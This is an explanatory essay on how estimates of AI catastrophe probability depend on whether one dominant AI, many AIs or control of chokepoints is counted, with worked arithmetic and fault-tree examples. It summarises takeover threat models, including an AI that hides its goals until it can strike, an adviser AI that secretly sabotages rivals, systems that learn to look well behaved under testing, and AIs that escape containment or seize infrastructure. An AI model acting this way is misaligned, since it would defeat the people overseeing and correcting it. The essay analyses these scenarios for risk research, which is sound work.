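# How AI catastrophe probability estimates change when no single AI has to take over the world

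## What the estimates measure and the terms they use

Researchers who study long-term AI risk often estimate the probability that advanced AI will lead to catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some have in mind a single AI system that becomes more powerful than every rival and takes over the world. Others count any future in which humans permanently lose control, whether to one system or to thousands.

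Whether a new scenario should raise a forecaster's total depends on what the original estimate measured. For example, a forecaster might give 10% to a takeover by one AI before 2100, then read an argument that humans could also lose control to many AIs, none of which rules the others, and give that 4%. The total should rise to 14% if the 10% covered only futures with one dominant AI and the 4% covers only futures without one. But the forecaster may have meant the 10% to cover any future in which AI ends up in charge, and pictured one AI because that is the familiar version. In that case the total stays at 10% and splits, perhaps into 6% and 4%. Some futures may also fit both descriptions, with many AIs pushing humans aside and one of them later beating the rest. Adding 10% and 4% would count those futures twice.

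### Singletons, decisive advantages and disempowerment

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The agency could be a machine or a tyrant, but it could also be a democratic world republic whose citizens keep their say over the future, so a singleton need not disempower anyone. Bostrom uses "agency" broadly enough to include a population of separate individuals who have all come to share the same values. This makes it harder to count AIs, because an engineer would count a million copies of one system, all working towards one goal, as many AIs, even though they are arguably a single agency under Bostrom's definition.

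A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group guide to the book, separates the question of whether an AI project will gain such an advantage from the question of whether it will use it to form a singleton. The usual historical illustration is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, the mathematician John von Neumann was among those who favoured preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union. A 1946 American plan would instead have placed the technology under an international agency. The plan failed, the monopoly ended, and no singleton formed. Whether the advantage was ever decisive is debatable.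 A commenter on Grace's guide pointed out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941–42.

Disempowerment is the permanent, collective loss of human influence over the future, whether or not humans survive. It does not require poverty or violence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, allow that a disempowered humanity could be numerous and materially prosperous. They count the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to take back the decisions they handed to machines.

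Disempowerment does not require a singleton. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith illustrates this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) with the example of chimpanzees, which have almost no power relative to humans even though no single human or human institution rules the world. Competition among humans has not given chimpanzees any power back. Similarly, many AI systems of comparable capability could compete and cooperate among themselves while humans have no say in the outcome. The example shows that such a world is coherent, but not that it is likely. Carlsmith also lists weaknesses in the wider comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and chimpanzees did not design humans, whereas humans will have a good deal of control over how they build AI.

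An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, a definition close to the one in Bostrom's *Existential Risk*. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveyed rival definitions, including loss of potential and loss of expected value, and thought it not completely clear what the concept means. For estimates of AI risk, the difficulty is in deciding whether human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives the step from one to the other its own probability, because someone could believe that the AIs that displaced humans would go on to build a good future. A forecaster who believes this will give disempowerment a higher probability than existential catastrophe from the same cause. An AI could also cause an existential catastrophe without taking over the world, for example by launching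 an attack that killed everyone and destroyed the machines it ran on.

### Three routes

A route is a type of causal path from advanced AI to catastrophe. On the single-system route, one AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. In the classic version, sketched by the researcher Kaj Sotala, an AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are, improves itself rapidly, escapes onto the internet, gathers resources in secret and then strikes. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) also describes an AI adviser that takes control without ever leaving its company. Its advice makes the company steadily more powerful, and code it has written secretly sabotages competing AI projects, until the company dominates the world with the adviser effectively in control. In both versions, the AI needs a very large lead. In a contribution to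 Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and he thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

In the multipolar route, several AIs of comparable power leave humans disempowered or extinct. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described two versions that he considered more realistic than the usual picture of one AI that takes its creators by surprise. The first, "going out with a whimper", starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their control over resources. As machine learning improves, society gets far better at achieving the measurable goals, and optimisation for them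 gradually outcompetes human reasoning about what people want. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice and patch the measures, but eventually patching becomes too complicated for humans and is left to machines that pursue some other measurable goal. A state that slows this process falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

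Christiano's second version, "going out with a bang", adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training might produce some by accident and would then reward them, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour mostly teaches such systems to look well behaved. They make themselves useful until society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few systems to go wrong, the disruption spreads, and the influence-seekers no longer have a reason to keep behaving well. Humans are left with many capable systems that they cannot remove, though no single AI planned the collapse or took over.

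In the discussion under the post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording led readers to overlook that the story ends with AI systems in control of military force. Christiano agreed that he had understated the end state, and guessed that a takeover by robots might follow the quieter loss of control by about a year. Shulman also raised a case that is hard to classify, in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's AIs and robot army stay under human control, and the arrangement lasts. Well over a billion people would have lost control of their countries, but the definition of disempowerment above would not apply because humanity as a whole would have kept some influence. Two forecasters who agree on the chance of that future could therefore report different totals, depending on whether they count it.

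Gradual disempowerment, a more recent account of the multipolar route, does not require power-seeking machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have never been able to run without human labour and thought. Wages make up around 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending around 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and firms that insist on human oversight lose to firms that drop it. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, since companies that have gained economic power can use it to shape law and public opinion.

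Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. They argue that making each AI faithful to its designers would not be enough to stop the process, because the problem lies in the incentives of the institutions that use the AIs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, replies that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If so, estimates of the probability of catastrophe by this route should account for the chance that progress is interrupted.

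In the narrower chokepoint route, AI controls a few systems that society cannot do without, but not the whole world. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, described a network of interdependent AIs that people could no longer switch off, for the same reason that they cannot switch off the internet or the power grid. Carlsmith noted that automated factories, weapons and electrical grids would be easier for an AI to seize than infrastructure that needs people to operate it. Sotala calls a lower threshold of this kind a major strategic advantage, meaning advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where "catastrophic" means serious global damage and at least ten million deaths. That is still far short of an existential catastrophe, so an estimator who starts from chokepoints also has to estimate how likely the damage is to lead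 to a permanent loss.

The routes can also overlap. An AI might use its control of a power grid to take over the world, or several rival AIs might each control a different chokepoint. The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, suggested a path that begins with many AIs and ends with one. In his scenario, AI-run companies gain so much from merging that some countries let a single AI control their whole economy, and that AI eventually gains a decisive advantage over humanity. Anyone adding up the probabilities of the routes has to assign each such future to one route so that it is counted only once.

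### Subjective probabilities and premise chains

The figures that forecasters attach to these routes are subjective probabilities. Each states how confident one person is, and none is based on an observed frequency, because nobody has a sample of civilisations that built advanced AI. A forecaster who gives 10% is as confident as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. For most events, betting odds offer a rough check on such confidence. Bostrom remarked in *Existential Risks*, an earlier paper, that odds can illustrate the idea but cannot define it here, since nobody could collect on a winning bet that humanity will go extinct. Forecasters may also revise their estimates substantially. Carlsmith called his own highly unstable and roughly doubled it within about a year.

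Few forecasters can judge a catastrophe decades away in a single step, so many break it into a premise chain. This is a list of conditions, each with a conditional probability, which is the chance that the condition holds assuming that the earlier ones do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives

- 50% to the arrival, by 2100, of AI that plans better than people do;
- 40% to some of that AI seeking power its makers never intended, if it arrives;
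- 25% to one such AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage and ending human control for good, if both earlier conditions hold.

Out of 1,000 imagined futures, 500 meet the first condition, 200 of those meet the second and 50 of those meet the third. The total is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%. In general form:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given". The conditions need not be independent, but each figure must assume that the earlier conditions hold, and Carlsmith warned that people find this hard. A forecaster who judges the third condition by today's world, where a takeover by one AI sounds outlandish, might give it 5% instead of 25%. The total then drops from 5% to 1% only because the forecaster didn't fully assume the first two conditions.

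A chain covers only the futures in which every condition holds, which is why Carlsmith regards his total as a lower bound. In the invented chain, the third condition excludes every catastrophe without a dominant AI. Rewording it to "humans lose control for good, to one AI or to many" may raise the 25% but cannot lower it, because every future that met the old wording also meets the new one. The second condition would still exclude gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any AI seeking power. A forecaster who drops the single-AI assumption from one condition may therefore still leave out some multipolar futures.

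The outcome and deadline also restrict what a figure covers. Suppose one forecaster gives 3% to human extinction by 2070 and another gives 12% to disempowerment by 2100. The two might agree about everything, because the second figure also counts futures in which humans survive without influence and futures in which the loss comes after 2070. Some forecasters also give a figure that assumes very advanced AI gets built, which removes a premise from the chain and raises the number. Sienicki and Sienicki rule out combining estimates directly when their endpoints, time horizons or background assumptions differ. A comparison needs both figures from the same person. Anyone who gives 12% to disempowerment by 2100, in the sense that includes extinction, cannot consistently give more than 12% to extinction by 2070.

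## Estimates that require one dominant AI

The best-known argument for catastrophe through a single dominant AI comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) reconstructs the book's thesis as the claim that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. The thesis includes no numerical probability, but other researchers later modeled the same type of scenario and estimated probabilities for its steps.

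### Bostrom's argument

The argument has four main premises:

1. An AI that can improve itself goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, which Bostrom calls a fast takeoff.
2. The first AI to do this gains a decisive strategic advantage and can form a singleton.
3. Its final goals may be nothing like human goals.
4. Whatever its goals are, it will probably seek more resources, because resources help with almost any goal.

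Human bodies contain useful atoms, and people need land, energy and food that an AI could put to other uses. The first superintelligence could therefore have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

The speed of takeoff helps determine how far ahead the leader ends up. According to Grace's guide, leading projects in Bostrom's historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If a rival is six months behind, a takeoff lasting ten years would probably leave two AIs of similar strength. A takeoff lasting three months would end before the rival's began. Even a rival whose takeoff begins before the leader's ends could lose, because a short delay can leave it much weaker. If the leader's ability doubles every week, a rival four weeks behind on the same path has a sixteenth of the leader's ability.

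Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such a lead to form a singleton. One reason is that human groups tend to be averse to risk, which a commenter on the guide illustrated with the American nuclear monopoly. The United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction, but an AI with no aversion to risk and much larger ambitions might accept it.

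The third premise rests on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), an interview, illustrates the fourth with a superintelligent agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. The agent might eliminate humans because they could switch it off, which would result in fewer paperclips, and it might also want their atoms.

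Bostrom argues that engineers might not notice such goals in testing, because an AI could cooperate while it is weak and strike once nobody can stop it. He calls this the "treacherous turn". The AI need not plan it from the start. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and earns money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides the idea until it is strong enough to carry it out.

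Only the second premise needs a single system. A hundred competing AIs could all have strange goals and want more energy and land, and several projects could go through a fast takeoff within days of one another. The second premise puts one AI above all its rivals and explains why humans cannot resist. The catastrophe depends only on humans being unable to resist, which could also be true if many AIs together outmatched them. But a probability assigned to the premise as worded covers only the single-system route. The same is true of the premises in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, which concern what a superintelligence would do once it had a decisive strategic advantage.

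Much of the disagreement with Bostrom is about this premise. In his contribution to Grace's guide, Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. A technology is worth more when more people use it, so its inventors normally sell or lease it. A group that keeps it secret does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and loses its lead unless the technology makes up for the group's small size. A commenter replied that an AI project would not need to outproduce the whole economy, since it could steal, or gain control of the world's armies. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing theirs. He agreed that a very fast jump in capability, especially a surprising one, could produce a decisive advantage.

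Takahashi gave a computational reason to doubt that a small lead would let one AI dominate its rivals. The AI would have to predict what they will do, and the computation that many such problems require grows steeply with the number of variables. Extra computing power therefore improves foresight only slightly, and an AI would need an overwhelming advantage to be sure of winning. But Takahashi allowed that one AI could gain a temporary lead by chance and might make it permanent before the others caught up.

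These are reasons to think no single AI will dominate, but humans could still lose control. Christiano himself later wrote the two multipolar stories described above.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, modelled this type of scenario as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to study the safety of nuclear power plants. The tree has an accident at the top, and logic gates connect each event to the events below it that could combine to cause it.

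Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the lower events happen, while under an OR gate any one of them is enough. Suppose a pump fails with probability 0.4 and its backup independently fails with probability 0.5. If either pump alone can cool the reactor, cooling stops only when both fail, so the gate is AND and the probability is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the reactor needs both pumps, cooling stops when either fails, so the gate is OR. The probability that neither fails is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so cooling stops with probability 0.7. Adding 0.4 and 0.5 would give 0.9, because it double-counts the cases where both pumps fail.

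At the top of Barrett and Baum's tree, an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, causes a major global catastrophe. An AND gate connects this to two events. The superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, and it then acts unsafely. The first of these requires that

- it is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself;
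- someone builds a "seed AI", an AI capable of starting that process;
- containment fails.

The second requires that

- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

All six conditions have to hold, so removing any one of them prevents this catastrophe.

Further gates divide some of the conditions. A seed AI could be a new design, a software copy of a whole human brain, or some other type, and any one of these is enough. The brain copy has its own AND gate, because someone would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital model and run the model.

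Barrett and Baum define containment as anything that stops an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It has two parts, limits on takeoff and containment of the finished superintelligence. The limits can fail in a fast or slow takeoff, and in either case the growth can come from more hardware, better hardware or better software. Containment of the superintelligence fails if nobody tries it or if the AI escapes. Barrett and Baum join the failures of the two parts with "or" in one sentence and "and" in the next. Only "and" fits their definition, because a superintelligence that had taken off but could not escape its confinement would have no decisive advantage.

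Barrett and Baum list three kinds of attempt to make the AI's goals safe: proving mathematically before launch that they are safe, training the AI towards safe goals during takeoff, and anything else. Each can fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the code has an error, an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, so this part of the tree has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries at the bottom.

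Barrett and Baum also drew a second version of the goals branch, with gates labelled "AND/OR?", because they did not know which gate was right. If safety measures before launch and measures during takeoff would each be enough alone, both have to fail before the goals become unsafe, and the gate is AND. If safe goals need both, one failure is enough to make them unsafe, and the gate is OR. With the failure probabilities from the pump example, the chance of unsafe goals is 20% with an AND gate and 70% with an OR gate.

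Barrett and Baum's tree covers one dominant AI or a group that acts together, which could count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. They allowed for a takeoff that produces "one or more" superintelligences, but they used Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, and two opposed AIs cannot both be able to dominate the world completely. If AIs stop one another from gaining that advantage, Barrett and Baum count this as a form of containment called "AI enforcement", which prevents the catastrophe in their tree if it succeeds. But in a multipolar catastrophe, the AIs could hold one another in check this way while humans lost control to all of them.

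Barrett and Baum's tree has an "other" branch for unfamiliar kinds of seed AI and for unfamiliar safety methods, but no top-level branch for catastrophes that happen without a takeoff. They also assumed in the model that disempowerment, meaning humanity's loss of control over its future, is not a catastrophe in itself, but Carlsmith's estimate includes disempowerment by many AIs.

### Putting numbers on the tree

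The 2016 model has no probabilities. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) added some to compare Bostrom's views with those of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised Bostrom's book. It assigns a probability of 1 to three of the six conditions: that superintelligence through takeoff is possible, that someone builds a seed AI, and that nothing deters the result. Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about the other three.

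Researchers disagree over whether an AI could hide bad values while still less intelligent than people. Bostrom's treacherous turn implies that it could. Goertzel thought such an AI would find it too hard to keep up its lies, and would misbehave in front of its makers before it learned to deceive them. Baum and colleagues named this the "sordid stumble". If Goertzel is right, people have more warning and containment is more likely to work. The effect on the probability is small, because containment also depends on other things, such as the speed of takeoff.

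Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI human values. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with anything like human values. Goertzel, drawing on Sotala, replied that AIs are getting better at learning complicated things, and that human values may be only somewhat harder to learn than other concepts.

The last disagreement is about what happens to an AI's values as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom expected an AI to protect its goals from change, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. Goertzel suggested that superintelligent minds might converge on a universal set of values, such as joy, growth and choice, though he accepted that people today might find some versions of those values abhorrent.

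Baum and colleagues chose a probability to represent each man's position on each point, then weighted the positions by how plausible they found them:

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom's | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
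| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 | | 0.25 |

Each weighted value is an average, which for containment is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. The final probability of catastrophe is 25%, compared with 51% on Bostrom's positions alone and 10% on Goertzel's. Equal weights give 26%.

Baum and colleagues inferred these probabilities from Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments, since neither man supplied his own, and described the estimates as low-effort and meant mainly for illustration. The method of averaging also affects the result. The 26% figure comes from weighting each condition separately, which assumes that being right about one dispute makes neither man more likely to be right about the next. If one of them were right about everything, with equal chances for each, the answer would be the average of 51% and 10%, or about 31%.

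Baum and colleagues thought that 25% was probably too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, partly because it assumed that someone would build a seed AI, which they considered far from certain. If the chance of that were 10%, the result would fall to 2.5%. They added that Bostrom and Goertzel could both be wrong, in which case the answer could be almost anything. These caveats concern the probabilities in the tree. The tree also omits other catastrophes, which can only make its result too low as a figure for the total risk.

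### The term the models leave out

The size of that omission follows from the law of total probability. Let C be an AI catastrophe by some deadline and D the event that one system gains dominance by then. Every future either contains D or does not, so

P(C) = P(D) × P(C | D) + P(not D) × P(C | not D)

The first term covers catastrophes in futures where one AI becomes dominant, and the second covers all the others. A chain of premises that includes a decisive strategic advantage gives only the first term. Treating the result as the total sets the second term to zero, which means assuming either that one AI is certain to dominate or that no AI catastrophe can happen otherwise.

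Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives 30% to one system gaining dominance, 50% to catastrophe if that happens and 10% to catastrophe if it does not. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, 300 have a dominant AI and 150 of those end in catastrophe. Of the other 700, 70 do. The total is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22

or 22%, compared with 15% for the first term alone.

The omission is larger for people who doubt that one AI will dominate. If the same forecaster gave dominance only a 5% chance, the first term would be 2.5% and the second 9.5%, so a single-system estimate would omit about four-fifths of the 12% total. An argument against dominance lowers the total by less than it lowers the first term, because futures without a dominant AI still carry some risk of catastrophe. Moving the probability of dominance from 30% to 5% cuts the first term from 15% to 2.5%, but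 the total falls only from 22% to 12%. If catastrophe were equally likely with and without a dominant AI, the probability of dominance would not affect the total.

The 10% in this example is an average over very different futures. Takahashi's scenarios without a dominant system range from a world of rival superintelligences to one in which AI never learns to act without human instructions. If AI never learned to do so in 200 of the 700 futures, and none of those 200 ended in catastrophe, all 70 catastrophes would come from the other 500. The risk in a world of many capable AIs would then be 14%. A forecaster who pictured only that world and multiplied 14% by 0.7 would get 9.8% for the second term instead of the correct 7%.

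The 2017 model fits the same formula. Because Baum and colleagues set the other conditions to 1, the probability that an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage is the probability that containment fails, 0.51. The probability of catastrophe after that is 0.55 × 0.905, or about 0.50. Containment works in the other 49% of futures, and the model includes no catastrophes in them. If one in ten of those futures ended in catastrophe some other way, the total probability of catastrophe would rise from 25% to about 30%.

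Barrett and Baum can reasonably reply that they set out to model one type of scenario. They wrote that other AI scenarios might also do great harm, and that this one had received enough attention to deserve its own treatment. A detailed model of one route to catastrophe can be useful even if it doesn't estimate the total probability of AI catastrophe. For instance, Baum and colleagues used their model to examine whether developers should isolate an AI from the outside world. Isolation makes containment less likely to fail, but it could also make it harder for the AI to learn human values from people, so the best amount of isolation depends on which effect is larger.

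Neither paper claims to give the total probability of AI catastrophe. The 2017 paper is easy to misread that way, because it describes the model as covering any event in which superintelligence causes a global catastrophe, although the tree requires a decisive strategic advantage. Baum and colleagues left the effect of launching several superintelligences to future work, and noted that it might be important to avoid catastrophe from every one of them. Repeating the tree for each launch would add chances for one AI to take over, but would still leave out futures in which none does.

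Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, separates rapid takeover by a single system, which he thinks Bostrom emphasizes, from gradual takeover by many. For both, he multiplies the probability that one or more AI systems are able to take over by the probability of catastrophe if they are. The first probability depends on six abilities, including strategic planning, hacking and economic productivity, all taken from Bostrom's list of what a single system would need. Baum does not give a number for the result because too little is known about how the abilities combine.

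## Control of chokepoints as a weaker requirement

An AI could destroy civilisation without being able to rule what was left. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) describes an AI whose attack wipes out all or much of humanity and the AI itself. This AI never achieves world domination, so it never has a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Barrett and Baum's fault tree would leave this catastrophe out. Sotala concludes that an argument about catastrophe can assume something weaker than a decisive strategic advantage. The Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests one reason domination may be much harder than destruction: a dominant agent may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

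It is less clear how often an AI would choose mutual destruction. AI Impacts, a research group, points out in a post that an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who run its power stations and make its chips, which last about five to seven years. The AI could first practise doing this work itself, but a secret chip factory would be harder to hide than a motive. An AI with long-term goals therefore has a reason to wait until it can survive alone. A commenter replied that the post overlooked obvious ways for an AI to reduce these problems. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI that does not care about its own survival, and an AI that does care could misjudge its chances. The post is therefore a reason to give Sotala's example a lower probability, but not to exclude it.

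Sotala uses a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which an AI has if it could cause a global disaster that kills at least ten million people. An AI might reach this level with a few crucial capabilities, such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation, while remaining worse than people at much else. The better the world's defences are, the more capability it would need.

Many catastrophes above this threshold are not existential. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala describes a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many developers build AIs that do not share human values and are not yet very capable. Each AI reasons that a rival may soon be stronger, so it attacks early even though it will probably fail. The attacks do catastrophic damage before people contain the AIs. Hundreds of millions might die in such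 a war, yet the survivors would still be in control and might recover completely. Sotala adds that the damage could weaken institutions and make it harder for them to coordinate and plan, so the next AI project to go out of control might do even more harm. A forecaster estimating the probability of existential catastrophe should count only the wars that end in permanent loss, either directly or through a later AI disaster that they made worse.

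A major strategic advantage also differs from control of a chokepoint, so a probability for one cannot be used as a probability for the other. An AI that started a pandemic could kill ten million people without controlling any infrastructure. An AI might control one country's payment system and still be unable to kill anything like that many people. Sotala also gives a major rather than a decisive advantage to the many AIs in his gradual takeover scenario, which belongs to the multipolar route.

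### A separate route or a step in another route

In the chokepoint route, AI controls a few vital systems, and losing them is enough to cause the catastrophe without any AI going on to dominate the world. Control of a chokepoint can also appear in an estimate as a step towards domination by one AI or disempowerment by many AIs.

Carlsmith lists several mechanisms that work as steps toward power. An AI could use more computing power to run more copies of itself or train new systems. It could use money to pay people to work for it, and automated factories and laboratories to build things without them. He thinks these mechanisms matter in roughly the same way whether one AI or many are seeking power. He also stresses that trying to gain power is much easier than gaining and keeping it. For example, an AI that wanted to make its own chips might need a factory that costs billions of dollars and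 is hard to hide.

A 2025 report by the think tank RAND treats access to physical systems as one requirement among several. According to The Sociable, RAND concluded that an AI could create a true threat of extinction only if it had

- the objective of causing extinction;
- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment under computer control;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers;
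- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection.

An AI that could shut down every power grid would control a chokepoint without dominating the world. The wiki entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a disaster requiring several conditions together can be no more probable than any one of them, while a disaster that any one condition is enough to cause must be at least as probable as each of them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% probability to AI controlling a chokepoint and believes that no AI could dominate the world without controlling one. The forecaster's probability of dominance can then be at most 25%. But the 25% sets no minimum for the probability of catastrophe, because people might regain control of the chokepoint.

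An AI that controls a chokepoint can go on to take over the world. Sotala notes in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that gradually handing work over to machines does not rule out a sudden jump in one machine's power. An AI that already ran large parts of society could later become far more powerful. If it then took over the world, its earlier control of those systems would be a step on the single-system route.

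Critical systems could also fail without any AI controlling them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes local disruptions that gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and social trust until a modest shock makes them fail together, possibly permanently. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, examines a similar process in a world that no single actor dominates. He includes cyberattacks by people and accidents in interconnected infrastructure, and argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve more study. The chokepoint route as defined here excludes these cases because no AI controls the systems that fail. A forecaster who includes them needs a broader premise and perhaps a different probability of catastrophe.

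### Reusing the old conditional probability

Replacing "one AI dominates the world" with "AI dominates the world or controls a chokepoint" makes the premise easier to meet, so its probability rises or stays the same. But the futures this adds are probably less dangerous, since people in them still hold power they would have lost to a dominant AI. If so, the probability of catastrophe given the premise falls.

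Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives 10% to dominance by one AI, with an 80% chance of existential catastrophe if it happens. The same forecaster gives 15% to AI controlling a chokepoint without any AI becoming dominant, with a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Out of 1,000 imagined futures:

| Future | Number | Chance of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI dominates | 100 | 80% | 80 |
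| AI controls a chokepoint, none dominates | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| Either | 250 | 38% | 95 |

The probability rises from 8% to 9.5%. In symbols, if D is dominance, K is chokepoint control without dominance and C is catastrophe, then

P(C and (D or K)) = P(D) × P(C | D) + P(K) × P(C | K) = 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.08 + 0.015 = 0.095

Now that the premise has a probability of 25%, a forecaster who wants to keep the estimate as a single chain has to replace the 80% in the next line with 38%, the average over all 250 futures. The 80% was estimated for a world that one AI rules, and in 150 of the 250 futures no AI does. Using 80% for those 150 futures would mean counting 120 catastrophes in them instead of 15. The result would be 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, more than double the right answer of 0.25 × 0.38 = 9.5%. The 9.5% still leaves out any catastrophes in the other 750 futures, including those in which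 many AIs disempower humanity without controlling a chokepoint.

Switching outcomes partway through the calculation causes a similar error. The forecaster might think that AI would kill ten million people in 60% of the chokepoint futures. That gives 0.15 × 0.6 = 9%, but adding it to the 8% for existential catastrophe would give 17%, which is not the probability of either outcome.

Searches found no published probability for the chokepoint route on its own, though one may exist. In the nearest work, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classified scenarios in which people lose control of AI but chose not to estimate their likelihood. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, knew of no numerical estimate for a global cyberattack, even one carried out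 by people. They put the chance of a near-total loss of industry at an average of 0.3% a year in one model and 0.09% in another, but these figures cover solar storms, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes, so they are not estimates of AI risk.

The result therefore depends on the forecaster's guess about how likely existential catastrophe is after chokepoint control. If that chance were 1% instead of 10%, the total in the example would be 8.15%. At 50%, it would be 15.5%.

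### Whether the loss would be permanent

Most of the disagreement about that guess is over whether the loss would be permanent. People might retake the system from the AI, replace it with another system, or rebuild it after a collapse. The catastrophe is existential only if all of these fail for good, or if nobody is left to try.

Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AIs will seize infrastructure and that people will contain them. A frightening incident could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even a worldwide ban on some automated systems. High-profile nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. But he also describes cases where retaking control would be extremely damaging. An AI might have copied itself so widely that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying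 every existing computer. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might even cut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI, in which case the attempt to regain control would cause the industrial collapse.

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from MIRI, an institute that wants AI developers to stop before they build superintelligence, is much less hopeful. It predicts that people will willingly hand over the power grid, the financial system and the internet because AI will run them better. The essay argues that people could physically switch off a dangerous AI, but that we shouldn't expect them to agree to do it. If a hospital uses AI to save two hundred patients a week instead of one hundred, removing the AI means letting a hundred more patients die each week. In 1931, the US government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes in memory of Thomas Edison,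 but critics objected to the cost and the danger, and the country settled for a voluntary dimming of lights.

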